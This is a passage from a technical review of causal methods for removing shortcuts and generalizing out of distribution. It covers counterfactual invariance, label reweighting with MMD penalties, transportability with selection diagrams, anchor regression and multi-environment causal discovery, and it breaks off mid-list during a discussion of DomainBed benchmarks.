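Yes, it does. If the training data record the suspected shortcut, such as the type of background in each photograph, we can train a classifier whose predictions are statistically independent of the shortcut. This constraint has two versions, and each gives bad results on some tasks. To choose between them, we need to know whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features, and why the label and the shortcut are correlated. A rough causal sketch, with far less detail than a full causal graph, is enough to show both.

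### Changing only the shortcut

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common way of testing text classifiers. A tester replaces "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a film review and checks whether the predicted star rating changes. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a variable Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

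where X(z) is the input we would have seen if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. In the film example, Z is the genre, which the actor's name suggests. A constant prediction also satisfies the definition, so the aim is to find the most accurate predictor that does.

We could enforce this directly if we could produce X(z′) for every training example, for instance by replacing the background of a photograph. Changing only the tone of a whole review is much harder. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for a consequence of the definition that they can check in ordinary data.

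Let C be the part of the input that Z does not affect, such as the animal's shape when Z is the background. A counterfactually invariant predictor uses only C. Its predictions are therefore independent of Z whenever C is, which we can check using d-separation.

### Three causal sketches

In each sketch, Z affects the rest of the input, and Y and Z are correlated although neither causes the other.

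- The label causes the features, and Y and Z have a common cause U. The path between C and Z is C ← Y ← U → Z. An example is predicting a film's star rating from a review, because the reviewer's rating determines the wording. Fans of romantic comedies may rate all films more highly than horror fans do, which links rating and genre.
- The features cause the label, and Y and Z have a common cause U. The path is C → Y ← U → Z. An example is predicting whether readers will vote a product review helpful. Book reviews may be more positive than clothing reviews, and book buyers may also vote "helpful" more readily.
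- The features cause the label, and both Y and Z affect whether an example enters the dataset (S). The path is C → Y → S ← Z. For instance, a website might keep only reviews that are positive or that readers found helpful. Any negative review in the data is then a helpful one.

For film ratings, Y is not a collider, so the path through Y stays open until we condition on it. A counterfactually invariant predictor's output is therefore usually correlated with genre overall, but independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. We call this the label-conditional constraint.

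When helpful votes and tone share a common cause, Y is a collider and blocks the path as long as we do not condition on it. The predictions are therefore independent of tone over all the reviews. We call this the marginal constraint. The predictions are usually not independent of tone among the helpful reviews alone, because a brief review that readers still found helpful is more likely to be about a book, and therefore more likely to be positive.

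With selection, the collider is S. The dataset includes only selected examples, so it already conditions on S, which opens the path. Conditioning on Y closes the path again, so the label-conditional constraint is the right one, provided that Z has no effect on Y through the text. If cheerful people write longer reviews and readers find those more helpful, there is a second path on which Y is a collider, and conditioning on Y opens it. If the features cause the label and there is both a common cause and selection, neither constraint follows.

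### What the wrong constraint does

The photographs of cows and camels are anticausal, because the animal determines the shape in the picture. Suppose half the animals are cows and 90% of each kind stand on their usual ground. A perfect shape classifier predicts "cow" for 90% of the pictures with grass and 10% of those with sand, so it violates the marginal constraint. A classifier that ignores the background can satisfy this constraint only if it ignores shape as well. A classifier that can use both can satisfy it with at most 60% accuracy, for example by making the predictions in the last column.

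| Photograph | Share of the data | Perfect shape classifier predicts "cow" | Classifier under the marginal constraint predicts "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45% | 100% | 56% |
| Cow on sand | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Camel on grass | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Camel on sand | 45% | 0% | 44% |

This classifier predicts "cow" for half the pictures on each kind of ground, as the constraint requires, by misclassifying some animals on their usual ground. Its predictions therefore still depend on the background, but in the opposite direction.

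The label-conditional constraint can fail in the opposite setting, where the features cause the label. Suppose half of all reviews are positive reviews of books and the other half are negative reviews of clothing. Half of each kind are detailed. The second column of the table gives the probability that readers find a review helpful, which depends on the product and whether the review is detailed, but not on its tone.

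| Review | Probability of being helpful | Predictor that uses only detail predicts "helpful" | Predictor under the label-conditional constraint predicts "helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, negative | 50% | 100% | 84% |
| Brief, negative | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed, positive | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Brief, positive | 50% | 0% | 16% |

The predictor that uses only detail is counterfactually invariant, but it violates the label-conditional constraint. Among helpful reviews, it predicts "helpful" for 83% of the negative ones and 64% of the positive ones. The predictor in the last column satisfies the constraint, since it predicts "helpful" for 70% of helpful reviews and 30% of unhelpful ones regardless of tone. But changing only a review's tone from negative to positive makes this predictor 16 percentage points more likely to predict "helpful". Both predictors are 70% accurate on these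 data. If book reviews became negative and clothing reviews positive, the predictor that uses only detail would stay at 70%, and the other would fall to about 64%.

### What counterfactual invariance guarantees

Veitch and colleagues consider test distributions with the same causal graph and the same share of each label as the training data. Only the distribution of the common cause, or the rule for selecting examples, may differ. They prove that, under certain conditions, the counterfactually invariant predictor that is most accurate on the training distribution is also the most accurate such predictor on the test distribution.

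When the label causes the features, this follows from Bayes' rule. The distribution of C given Y and the share of each label both stay the same, so the probability of each label given C does too. When the features cause the label, the result requires that Z have no effect on Y through the input. If there is a common cause, its effect on Y must also add to that of C without interacting with it. Otherwise, detail could make book reviews more helpful and clothing reviews less so, and the right prediction for a detailed review would depend on the mix of products.

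The counterfactually invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case risk. Suppose a spot appears on a scan only if the patient has a disease and has also received a dye. A patient with a spot then has the disease in every hospital, but the invariant predictor cannot use the spot because the dye affects whether it appears. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk if the label and the shortcut have no such joint effects on the input and each value of the shortcut occurs with more than one label.

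### Why independence does not ensure invariance

Counterfactual invariance implies one of the two constraints, but satisfying that constraint does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Suppose the input contains Z and the result of a fair coin toss, each recorded as 0 or 1, and a predictor outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It outputs 1 half the time for either value of Z, so its predictions are independent of Z. But changing Z with the coin toss held fixed reverses every prediction.

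*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of independences limits how often predictions change when Z changes. It also shows that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only variables that Z does not affect, directly or indirectly. If Z affects every variable, only constant predictions are invariant. As with faithfulness, this result rules out only exact coincidences, so near-invariance can still be common and may be good enough in practice.

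Whether the constraints help is therefore partly an empirical question. Veitch and colleagues tested them by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, with a penalty for violating one constraint or the other. In one anticausal task, they added a meaningless suffix to common words in Amazon reviews so that the suffix correlated with the review's score. Switching the suffix changed 1.4% of predicted labels under the best label-conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best marginal penalty, and the marginal penalty also reduced accuracy.

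Veitch and colleagues also swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews. In another anticausal task, predicting whether the product was clothing, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps. In predicting helpfulness, where the text causes the label, the marginal penalty improved accuracy under shift. Without a penalty, the model did worse than chance on the most strongly shifted helpfulness data. These results support the theory, although Veitch and colleagues set the strength of the correlations themselves, by choosing which reviews to include or how many votes counted as helpful.

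A test on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, used a shortcut already in the data. Pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "not" are more likely to have the label "contradiction". The task is anticausal because annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label. The label-conditional penalty considerably improved worst-group accuracy, but the marginal penalty did not improve it.

### When only the environment is known

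Often nobody has recorded the shortcut, but we know which environment each example came from. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) discusses a system that screens photographs of the retina for an eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affected the photographs, and performance varied between clinics.

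Wang and Veitch define a class of shifts called Causally Invariant with Spurious Associations (CISA), in which all environments share one causal model and differ only in the distribution of an unobserved common cause of Y and Z. They prove that every such set of environments has one of three structures. Applying d-separation to the environment instead of Z shows what stays the same across environments in each structure.

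| Structure | Example | Same in every environment | Constraint on the learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y causes C | Eye disease and retinal photographs | Distribution of C given Y | Same distribution within each label |
| C causes Y, and the common cause affects Y directly | Review quality and helpful votes | Distribution of C | Same distribution overall |
| C causes Y, and the common cause affects Y only through C | Diagnosis from tests that reflect both causes and effects of a disease | Distribution of Y given C | Same relation to the label, as in IRM |

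Each method in the last column relaxes counterfactual invariance only for the case in its own row. Applied to a case in another row, it can make a model rely more on the shortcut.

IRM requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment, which fits the structure in the last row. In the anticausal case, this requirement usually fails if the share of each label varies between environments. Suppose a digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time, whichever label it has. If 10% of the labels are positive, an image with a positive shape has a 25% chance of having a positive label. If 90% are positive, the chance is 96%. The best classifier therefore differs between environments even if it uses only shape.

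Wang and Veitch tested this on a two-variable version of Colored MNIST, with four training environments in which the share of positive labels ranged from 10% to 90%. The predictor trained with IRM kept using color. We calculate from its reported outputs that its accuracy was 42.5% on the test data, where the color relation was reversed. Weighting the examples so that labels were equally common in every environment raised accuracy to the 75% possible from shape alone.

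The same weighting caused IRM to fail when Wang and Veitch made shape the cause of the label. Before weighting, shape matched the label 75% of the time in every environment. Afterward, it matched about 61% of the time in two environments and 72% in the other two. IRM then found no stable feature and made the same prediction for every image. People routinely balance the labels when they use IRM, often without mentioning it, so they can introduce a causal assumption without noticing.

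Finding the invariant features doesn't always make predictions robust. If the common cause affects the label directly, C can have a different relation to Y in every environment, and Wang and Veitch can guarantee nothing without further assumptions about how the common cause affects the label. In the anticausal case, the increase in risk depends on how much the label proportions change. If no label becomes more than twice as common, the risk of a predictor that uses only C can at most double. Invariant features ensure robust predictions without such conditions only in the causal structure that fits IRM.

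### Reweighting with shortcut labels

*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for the anticausal case. The label Y and the shortcut Z both affect the input X and are correlated, but neither causes the other. Y affects X only through a core part C, which one could in principle recover exactly from X. The training data include Z, but the classifier does not need it at test time.

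The method should work on every test distribution of the form

P(X | C, Z) · P(C | Y) · P(Y) · P_test(Z | Y).

The first three factors are the same as in training, so cows must be as common as before. The last factor can be anything, which means the background may have any relation to the animal.

One member of this family has no correlation between Y and Z, and Makar and colleagues prove that the most accurate predictor for it uses only C. That predictor also has the same risk on every distribution in the family, and no other predictor with this property has a lower risk. To imitate the uncorrelated distribution, they give each training example the weight

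P(y)P(z) / P(y, z).

If the labels and backgrounds are balanced and agree 90% of the time, a cow on grass has a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and a cow on sand has a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5. All four groups then have equal total weight. A perfect shape classifier predicts "cow" for half the weighted pictures on each kind of ground, so it now satisfies the marginal constraint.

When label and background agree in 100% of the training examples, P(y, z) is zero for a cow on sand, so the weights are undefined. The method therefore cannot handle this case, in which SITAR and Chroma-VAE improved on ordinary training without shortcut labels.

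Large weights also make the results depend on a few examples. By a standard formula, 1,000 photographs with weights of 0.56 and 5 contain about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. At 99% agreement, the weights are 0.51 and 50, and the equivalent number falls to about 40.

Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty and minimize

weighted average loss + α × MMD²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two distributions are. It is the largest difference between their averages over a chosen set of functions. Here it compares the network's features for the two values of Z, using the same weights. To choose the settings, Makar and colleagues first reject models whose MMD on validation data is significantly above zero, then take the most accurate of the rest.

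If the MMD is at most τ on the uncorrelated distribution, then

risk on any test distribution in the family ≤ risk on the uncorrelated distribution + 2τ.

A shift in the family changes only how often each background occurs with each label. This can raise the risk only if the loss for a label differs between backgrounds, and the penalty limits that difference. The proof assumes that the network's features determine the label exactly and that the set of functions in the MMD includes the relevant losses.

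With finite data, the penalty also reduces overfitting. For linear models, Makar and colleagues derive upper bounds on how easily a set of predictors can fit random noise. Forcing the MMD to zero lowers this bound by 29% if the input varies equally along the shortcut direction and the others, and by 68% if it varies three times as much along the shortcut direction. These figures compare upper bounds, so the actual benefit could be smaller. When the data must be weighted, the bound on the error also increases with the largest weight.

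### Birds and chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues first tested the method on pictures of gulls and warblers against water or land. When bird and background agreed in 90% of the training pictures, the method did better than the alternatives, especially on test data that differed strongly from the training data. Most of the improvement came from the weighted penalty. The penalty also helped when bird and background were uncorrelated in training, but that benefit disappeared when they replaced a cleaned selection of background pictures with the original set, which included many ambiguous ones.

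The second task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The training data left out many healthy women, so 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, half of each sex had pneumonia. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

| Method | No shift | Shift |
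|---|---|---|
| Weights and MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Label-conditional penalty, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Marginal penalty, no weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| V-REx | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Combining the weights and the penalty works best, although accuracy still falls by 0.10 under the shift. The results are averages of five runs, and under the shift the combination beats the label-conditional penalty by less than two standard errors. The theory also does not quite cover this shift, because the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 30% to 50%.

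The label-conditional penalty is correct for this graph, but it still scored low without a shift. Makar and colleagues suspect that it is hard to estimate, because it compares the two values of Z separately within each label. If 10% of the images in a training batch of 16 have the rarer label, there are only about two images to compare for that label. In further experiments on the bird pictures with batches of 16, the label-conditional penalty did much worse than their method.

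### More shortcuts and less exact labels

Makar and colleagues assume one known shortcut with two values. For a shortcut with more values, they suggest comparing every pair, which means 45 comparisons for ten types of background. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses permutation weighting, which handles several shortcuts at once and works with continuous or estimated shortcut labels. This method trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of shortcut and label from shuffled ones, then calculates the weights from the classifier's output. It doesn't require dividing the data into groups, but it cannot make up for combinations of shortcut and label that never occur in the data.

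Different shortcuts in the same dataset can also require different constraints. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no single independence constraint is right for every way an attribute can be related to the label. Their method, CACM, chooses a constraint for each attribute. They tested it on handwritten digits with shifts in color, rotation or both, and the table gives test accuracy.

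| Method | Color | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| Marginal matching | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| Label-conditional matching | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

CACM has a large advantage for color and for both shifts together, but almost none for rotation alone. It also uses more information, namely labels for the attributes and how each attribute is related to the digit's label.

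Researchers can measure an attribute's correlation with the label from data, but according to Kaur and colleagues, they generally cannot tell from the data alone whether it comes from a common cause, selection or an effect of the label on the attribute, so someone has to supply this knowledge. If the core features are correlated with the environment, for example because more women visit one hospital, the constraint must also hold within each environment.

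Even a suitable penalty can affect positive and negative examples differently. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applied IRM to a text dataset in which actors' names were the shortcut. Every penalty strength reduced reliance on the names compared with ERM, but the strongest penalties also reduced accuracy. At the highest strength, IRM reversed the names' effect for positive examples but only partly removed it for negative ones.

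Language models may make it practical to change the shortcut directly. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), an editor rewrites each test example once for every value of the shortcut, and the prediction is a weighted average of the classifier's outputs. The paper proves that this predictor has the same risk on every test distribution that preserves the label shares and the distribution of the core content given the label. The method needs no independence penalty, so it avoids the gap that Fawkes and Evans found between independence and invariance. The proof assumes that the classifier reproduces the training probabilities exactly and that the editor never alters the core content, so an editor that changes a review's meaning along with its tone would break the guarantee.

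## What can be proved if the graph is known or the possible shifts are restricted?

A rough causal sketch was enough to choose a constraint in the last section, but stronger assumptions allow stronger guarantees. If we know the full causal graph and which of its equations may change, we can work out whether a prediction carries over to a new environment, and bound its worst-case error if it does not. If all the equations are linear and environments differ only by amounts added to the variables, a single regression gives a worst-case guarantee, and we do not need to know the graph. If the graph is unknown but its equations never change, data from three environments can be enough to identify it, provided we measure every relevant variable and each variable's noise changes between environments.

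### Marking what may change

A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes, called selection nodes, that mark possible differences between the source environments, where we have data, and the target environment, where we want to predict. An arrow from a selection node to a variable means that the variable's equation or noise may differ in the target. Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption, because it means that the variable's equation and noise distribution are the same in every environment.

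A quantity is transportable if the available data determine its value in the target in every model that fits the diagram. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) studies this for causal effects when researchers can experiment on one population but only observe another.

Suppose that in a trial in one city, a drug cures 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones. Half the patients are young, so the overall cure rate is 60%. In a second city, only 20% of patients are young. If the only selection node points to age, the cure rate at each age is the same in both cities, and we can predict an overall cure rate of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48% for the second city.

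The same adjustment fails for a trait that only reflects age. Suppose the two cities have the same age distribution, and in the trial all the old patients and none of the young ones have gray hair. In the second city, half the old patients dye their hair, so only 25% of all patients are gray. Adjusting for hair color would give a cure rate of 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 80% = 70%, but the true rate is still 60%. In both examples, a trait that predicts recovery becomes less common, and we need the diagram to know whether to adjust for it.

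For larger diagrams, Pearl and Bareinboim use the do-calculus, a set of rules that turn expressions about interventions into expressions we can estimate. Researchers can apply them before collecting any data. According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), a formula for a causal effect exists if and only if the rules yield one. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a graphical criterion that works for any selection diagram.

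The diagram also shows which variables to measure. In a small example about preventing cognitive decline, *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) shows that adjusting for high blood pressure and one gene variant is enough. The source data must then include every treatment for every combination of these two traits.

### When a prediction carries over

A predictor keeps its relation to the label if its inputs d-separate the label from every selection node. In the running example, X1 → Y → X2, whether a predictor meets this condition depends on which variable the selection node points to.

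If the variable that marks the shift between source and target points to X1, conditioning on X1 blocks its only path to Y. The distribution of Y given X1 and X2 is then the same in the source and the target, so the best predictor in the source is also the best in the target. This is called covariate shift. To calculate the predictor's error in the target, we still need to know how common each input is there.

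If the selection node points to X2, then X2 is a collider between that node and Y, and using X2 as an input opens the path between them. Suppose s = 1 in the source. Targets with s = 1 and s = −1 both fit the diagram and the source data, but when X1 and X2 are both 1, the best prediction is 1 in the first target and 0 in the second. More source data can't show which prediction is right, but predicting from X1 alone is still safe.

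Unlabeled data from the target can help if we assume linear equations in addition to a selection diagram, which doesn't restrict the form of the equations. The covariance of X1 and X2 is s, so we could estimate s in the target without seeing Y and then calculate the best weights.

### Bounding the error when exact transfer is impossible

In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) look for the highest error that a classifier could have in any target that fits the source data and the diagram. In one example, the label Y has ten binary causes, C1 to C10. Y is 1 if an odd number of them equal 1, except that a hidden variable U reverses it 20% of the time. W copies U with occasional errors. Z copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. Only the distribution of C1 to C10 and the equation for W may change.

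| Inputs used | Error in first source | Error in second source | Error in one possible target | Highest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% | 90% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

The best classifier here uses Z, an effect of Y, instead of Y's causes, because the equation for Z never changes. Jalaldoust and colleagues found the same in a simulation of Alzheimer's disease in which the equation for blood pressure could change. Classifiers that relied on blood pressure fell to chance in the worst case, and one that used only a symptom did better.

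The last column of the table understates the risk because the search missed the worst target. In that target, C1 is almost always 1, the other causes are almost always 0, and W copies U perfectly. Y is then almost always the opposite of W, so Z is wrong whenever it copies W, which is 10% of the time. Even then, using Z is better than using the causes.

We can search exactly for the highest error in very small problems. If Y and its only parent are both binary, Y can depend on the parent in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, the same as the parent or the opposite. We can therefore replace Y's noise with a variable that picks one of these four functions. For two variables, we can then find the highest error by solving a linear program, which standard software does exactly. But with k binary parents there are 2^(2^k) functions, or about 10^308 for ten parents.

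Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore represent the equations with neural networks. They estimate every part of the distribution that transports directly from the sources. For the rest, they fit a network to the source data for each equation in each environment, sharing it between two environments if the diagram shows no change in that equation between them. They then adjust whatever is still undetermined in the target's networks to maximize the classifier's error. This works for larger problems, but gradient-based training can stop before it reaches the maximum.

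### Training against the worst possible target

The same search can train a classifier. Causal Robust Optimization (CRO) works as follows:

1. Start with any classifier.
2. Search for the target that fits the source data and the diagram and gives this classifier the highest error.
3. Draw examples from that target and add them to a collection of datasets.
4. Retrain the classifier to minimize its highest error over the collection.
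5. Repeat from step 2 until the new target raises the highest error by no more than a chosen tolerance.

Step 4 applies Group DRO to simulated targets instead of the source environments. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the procedure stops if the inputs and label have finitely many possible values, because each new target must eventually be close to an earlier one. With enough data, the final classifier's worst-case error is within the tolerance of the best possible, because step 4 finds the best classifier for the collection and every dataset in the collection comes from a possible target. The proof assumes that the search in step 2 finds the true maximum.

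CRO was tested on Colored MNIST, with the dataset's two usual training environments as the sources. The selection node points only to color. Group DRO here minimizes the higher of the two source environments' errors.

| Method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | 95% |
| Group DRO on the sources | 90% |
| IRM | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Classifier trained on gray images | 25% |
| CRO | about 25% |

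CRO reached the best possible worst-case error with its third classifier. The initial random classifier had 50% error, and in the first simulated target nearly all the positive images were green. The retrained classifier learned to use color, so its error was close to 100% in the next target, where the colors were reversed. No rule based on color works for both targets, so the third classifier used the digit's shape.

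The comparison is unequal, as Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge, because the other methods had no access to the diagram. CRO also uses a color label for every training image to train a network that draws digits in a given color. Anyone with those labels could remove the correlation more easily by reweighting the images, as Makar and colleagues do. CRO is more useful when several equations may change and no simple correction is available. Jalaldoust and colleagues expect the need for a graph to limit the approach to a narrow class of problems, since the causal structure behind images and text is hard to specify.

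### Linear equations and additive shifts

Anchor regression needs no graph, but restricts the equations and the shifts. Its model contains inputs X, a label Y, hidden variables H and an anchor A, such as the hospital or the year, that the other variables do not affect. X, Y and H are each a linear function of the others, plus noise and an amount that depends linearly on A. Environments therefore differ only in the amounts added to X, Y and H.

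The method splits the prediction error into the part that A predicts linearly and the remainder. If A records the environment, the first part is the average error in each environment. Anchor regression then minimizes

average squared remainder + γ × average squared part that A predicts.

At γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on differences in average error between environments.

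An example from *Anchor regression* shows why this protects against shifts. Let A be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

- X = A + H + u,
- Y = X + 2H + e,

where H, u and e are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The predictor bX has the error (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)u + e, so the objective is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)².

If the test environment replaces A with a fixed shift v, the expected squared error is the same expression with v² in place of γ. The objective therefore equals the highest error over all shifts with v² ≤ γ, and the slope (4 + γ)/(2 + γ) minimizes it. As γ grows, this slope falls from 1.67, the ordinary least squares value, toward the causal slope of 1.

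| Shift v | Ordinary least squares (slope 1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (slope 1.29) | Causal slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5 |

With γ = 5, anchor regression has the lowest error of the three for shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5. A theorem in *Anchor regression* extends the guarantee to any number of variables, for shifts up to a strength set by γ in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training. Two hospitals give only one such direction, so the guarantee does not cover a shift in a variable that does not differ between them.

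The most robust slope can differ from the causal one. If A shifts the hidden variable H instead of X, the anchor regression slope rises from 2.33 toward 3 as γ grows, away from the causal slope of 1. When H shifts by t, the error is 5 + 4t² with the causal slope but stays at 5 with a slope of 3. Anchor regression finds the better slope without information about which variable A affects, because the training data contain shifts of the same kind.

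The computation is a single least-squares problem. If all the variables have an overall average of zero, we multiply each variable's average in each environment by √γ, leave the deviations from that average unchanged, and run an ordinary regression. With γ = 9, for example, the differences between environment averages triple. The method doesn't search through subsets of variables, so it can handle hundreds of them.

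The user still has to choose γ. If the anchor is normally distributed and future environments come from the same distribution, γ = 3.84 minimizes the 95th percentile of the error across environments, because the square of a standard normal variable is below 3.84 with probability 95%.

The guarantee does not hold when shifts are not additive. In the running example, environments change the coefficient s in X2 = sY + h, but every variable has mean zero in every environment. Any linear predictor then has zero average error, so the penalty is zero for every γ. Anchor regression therefore gives the same weights as ordinary pooled regression and fails in the same way when the sign of s reverses. EILLS and invariance-guided regularization can detect the change in s because they compare regression relations instead of averages. The theorem also does not cover changes in noise variance.

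### Finding an unknown graph from three environments

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, assume that the equations stay fixed and only the distributions of the noise change. They prove that a base environment and two auxiliary environments identify the causal graph, regardless of how many variables it has and whether its equations are linear. By contrast, the theorem on recovering latent variables from pixels needed two more environments for each additional variable. The main assumptions are:

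- We measure all the variables, and they have no hidden common causes.
- The graph has no cycles.
- The function that turns the noise values into the measured variables is smooth and invertible.
- The noise of every variable changes between environments, and the changes do not line up in certain special ways.
- A version of faithfulness holds.

Two variables are enough to illustrate the argument. Let X = S and Y = F(X, T), where S and T are independent noise variables. Since F is invertible in T, each data point (x, y) determines the value of T.

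The logarithm of the density at (x, y) is the sum of three terms: one for S, one for T, and one for how F stretches space. The third term is the same in every environment, so subtracting the log-density in an auxiliary environment from the log-density in the base environment cancels it and leaves a function of S plus a function of T.

Only T depends on y, so the slope of this difference as y changes is the slope of the T function multiplied by the rate at which T changes with y. That rate depends on F and is the same for both auxiliary environments, so it cancels when we divide the slope for the first environment by the slope for the second. The resulting ratio depends only on T, which is independent of X, so the ratio is also independent of X.

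Both S and T contribute to the slope as x changes. Its ratio usually depends on both, and therefore on Y. The effect is the variable whose ratio does not depend on the other variable.

For a numerical example, let Y = X + T, with normal noise of mean 0 and the following variances.

| Noise | Base | First auxiliary | Second auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| T | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

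The log-density of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance V has slope −s/V at the value s. Subtracting the auxiliary slopes from the base slope gives S and 3S for the first noise variable, and 2T and T for the second. The ratio for y is 2T/T = 2 at every point. The ratio for x is

(S − 2T)/(3S − T) = (3x − 2y)/(4x − y).

At x = 1, this is 1/3 when y = 1 and −1/2 when y = 2, so it depends on y. Y is therefore the effect, although neither direction could be ruled out from the base environment alone.

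If the variance of T were 1/7 in the second auxiliary environment, both ratios would be 1/3 everywhere and the direction would remain unknown. Such exact proportions are unlikely, but proportions close to them make the direction hard to determine from finite samples.

With more variables, the method looks for one whose ratio is independent of all the others. That variable has no effects, so the method places it last in the causal order, removes it and repeats. Montagna and Locatello call this algorithm Multienvironment Causal Discovery (MCD) and present it mainly as a check on the theory.

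MCD was tested on simulated graphs with 3, 5, 10 and 20 variables, with 3,000 data points per environment and 20 random repetitions. Its estimated causal order ruled out about 10% of the true arrows with 3 variables and 30% with 20, compared with about 50% for a random order. Four methods designed for a single environment did no better than random, as expected, because one environment does not identify these graphs. The results do not show whether MCD beats other methods that use several environments.

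Increasing the data from 1,000 to 2,000 points per environment helped, but increasing it to 3,000 made little further difference. Using five or seven environments instead of three did not clearly help, which agrees with the theorem.

### Does the graph guarantee good predictions?

Montagna and Locatello conclude that two auxiliary environments allow trustworthy OOD generalization when the test data come from interventions on the model. They argue that once we know the graph, a standard formula called backdoor adjustment gives the distribution of Y after we set another variable to a chosen value. This is correct with unlimited data, as long as the noise in Y keeps a distribution we have already observed.

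However, the theorem requires the noise in Y to change between the training environments, so there is little reason to expect it to stay fixed in the test environment. In the running example, if the mean of Y's noise rises from 0 to 2, the causal predictor's squared error increases from 1 to 5. Changes of this size are ordinary in the simulations, which draw the noise means from the range −2 to 2. Invariant causal prediction instead assumes that Y's noise never changes.

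The claim is weaker still with finite data, because the theorem uses exact slopes of log-densities and there is no bound on how much data is needed to estimate them well enough. If a noise variance rises from 1 to 1.1, the slope changes by only 9%, so errors of 5% in each estimated slope could nearly hide the change. The ratio is also unstable where its denominator is close to zero. MCD avoids the division by using the direction of the pair of slopes, but it still has to estimate the slopes.

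The simulated graphs with 20 variables have about 48 arrows on average, so a 30% error rate means the estimated order rules out about 14 of them. The predictor loses a cause if one of these arrows points to the label, and it may treat an effect as a cause if one points away from the label. In the second case, it can fail when that effect's equation changes. Montagna and Locatello score only the causal order, not predictions in new environments, so their experiments support identification of the graph but not the claim about OOD generalization.

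The table compares what each approach needs and provides.

| Structure | Knowledge and data required | Guarantee | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known graph, transportable quantity | Selection diagram and data on the variables in the transport formula | Exact value in the target, with unlimited data | A check on the graph, then ordinary estimation |
| Known graph, quantity not transportable | Selection diagram and source data on its variables | Lowest worst-case error over all targets that fit, if the search is exact and the data are unlimited | Linear program for two variables; repeated training of neural networks for larger problems |
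| Linear equations, additive shifts | An anchor, such as the environment, and a choice of γ | Lowest worst-case squared error of any linear predictor, for shifts in the training directions up to the chosen strength | One least-squares problem |
| Unknown graph, fixed equations, changing noise | All variables measured in a base environment and two auxiliary ones | Correct graph with unlimited data, but no bound on prediction error | For MCD, grows with the cube of the number of data points |

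## Do methods with causal guarantees do better on real data?

In the comparisons published so far, methods with causal guarantees have usually not done better on real data than methods without them. On image datasets, well-tuned ERM has matched IRM and similar methods. On tabular data, predictors that use every available variable have done at least as well as those that use only likely causes. The theorems can still be correct, because real datasets often violate their assumptions. Many benchmarks also lack a shift strong enough to make shortcuts harmful, so they can't show the benefit of avoiding them.

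### Well-tuned ERM on images

In the 2010s, papers that introduced new methods used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, which made their results hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) addressed this with DomainBed, software that trains and tests every method under the same conditions. Domain generalization is a common name for OOD generalization from several training environments.

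The first release compared nine methods on seven image datasets. Two of these, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are artificial. The other five contain ordinary pictures and include PACS, which has images in four styles, and Terra Incognita, which has photographs of wild animals taken in different locations.

For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment for testing, trained on the others, and repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random combinations of settings per method and test environment, and ran the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways:

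- by accuracy on unused data from the training environments,
- by accuracy on a training environment that they left out of training,
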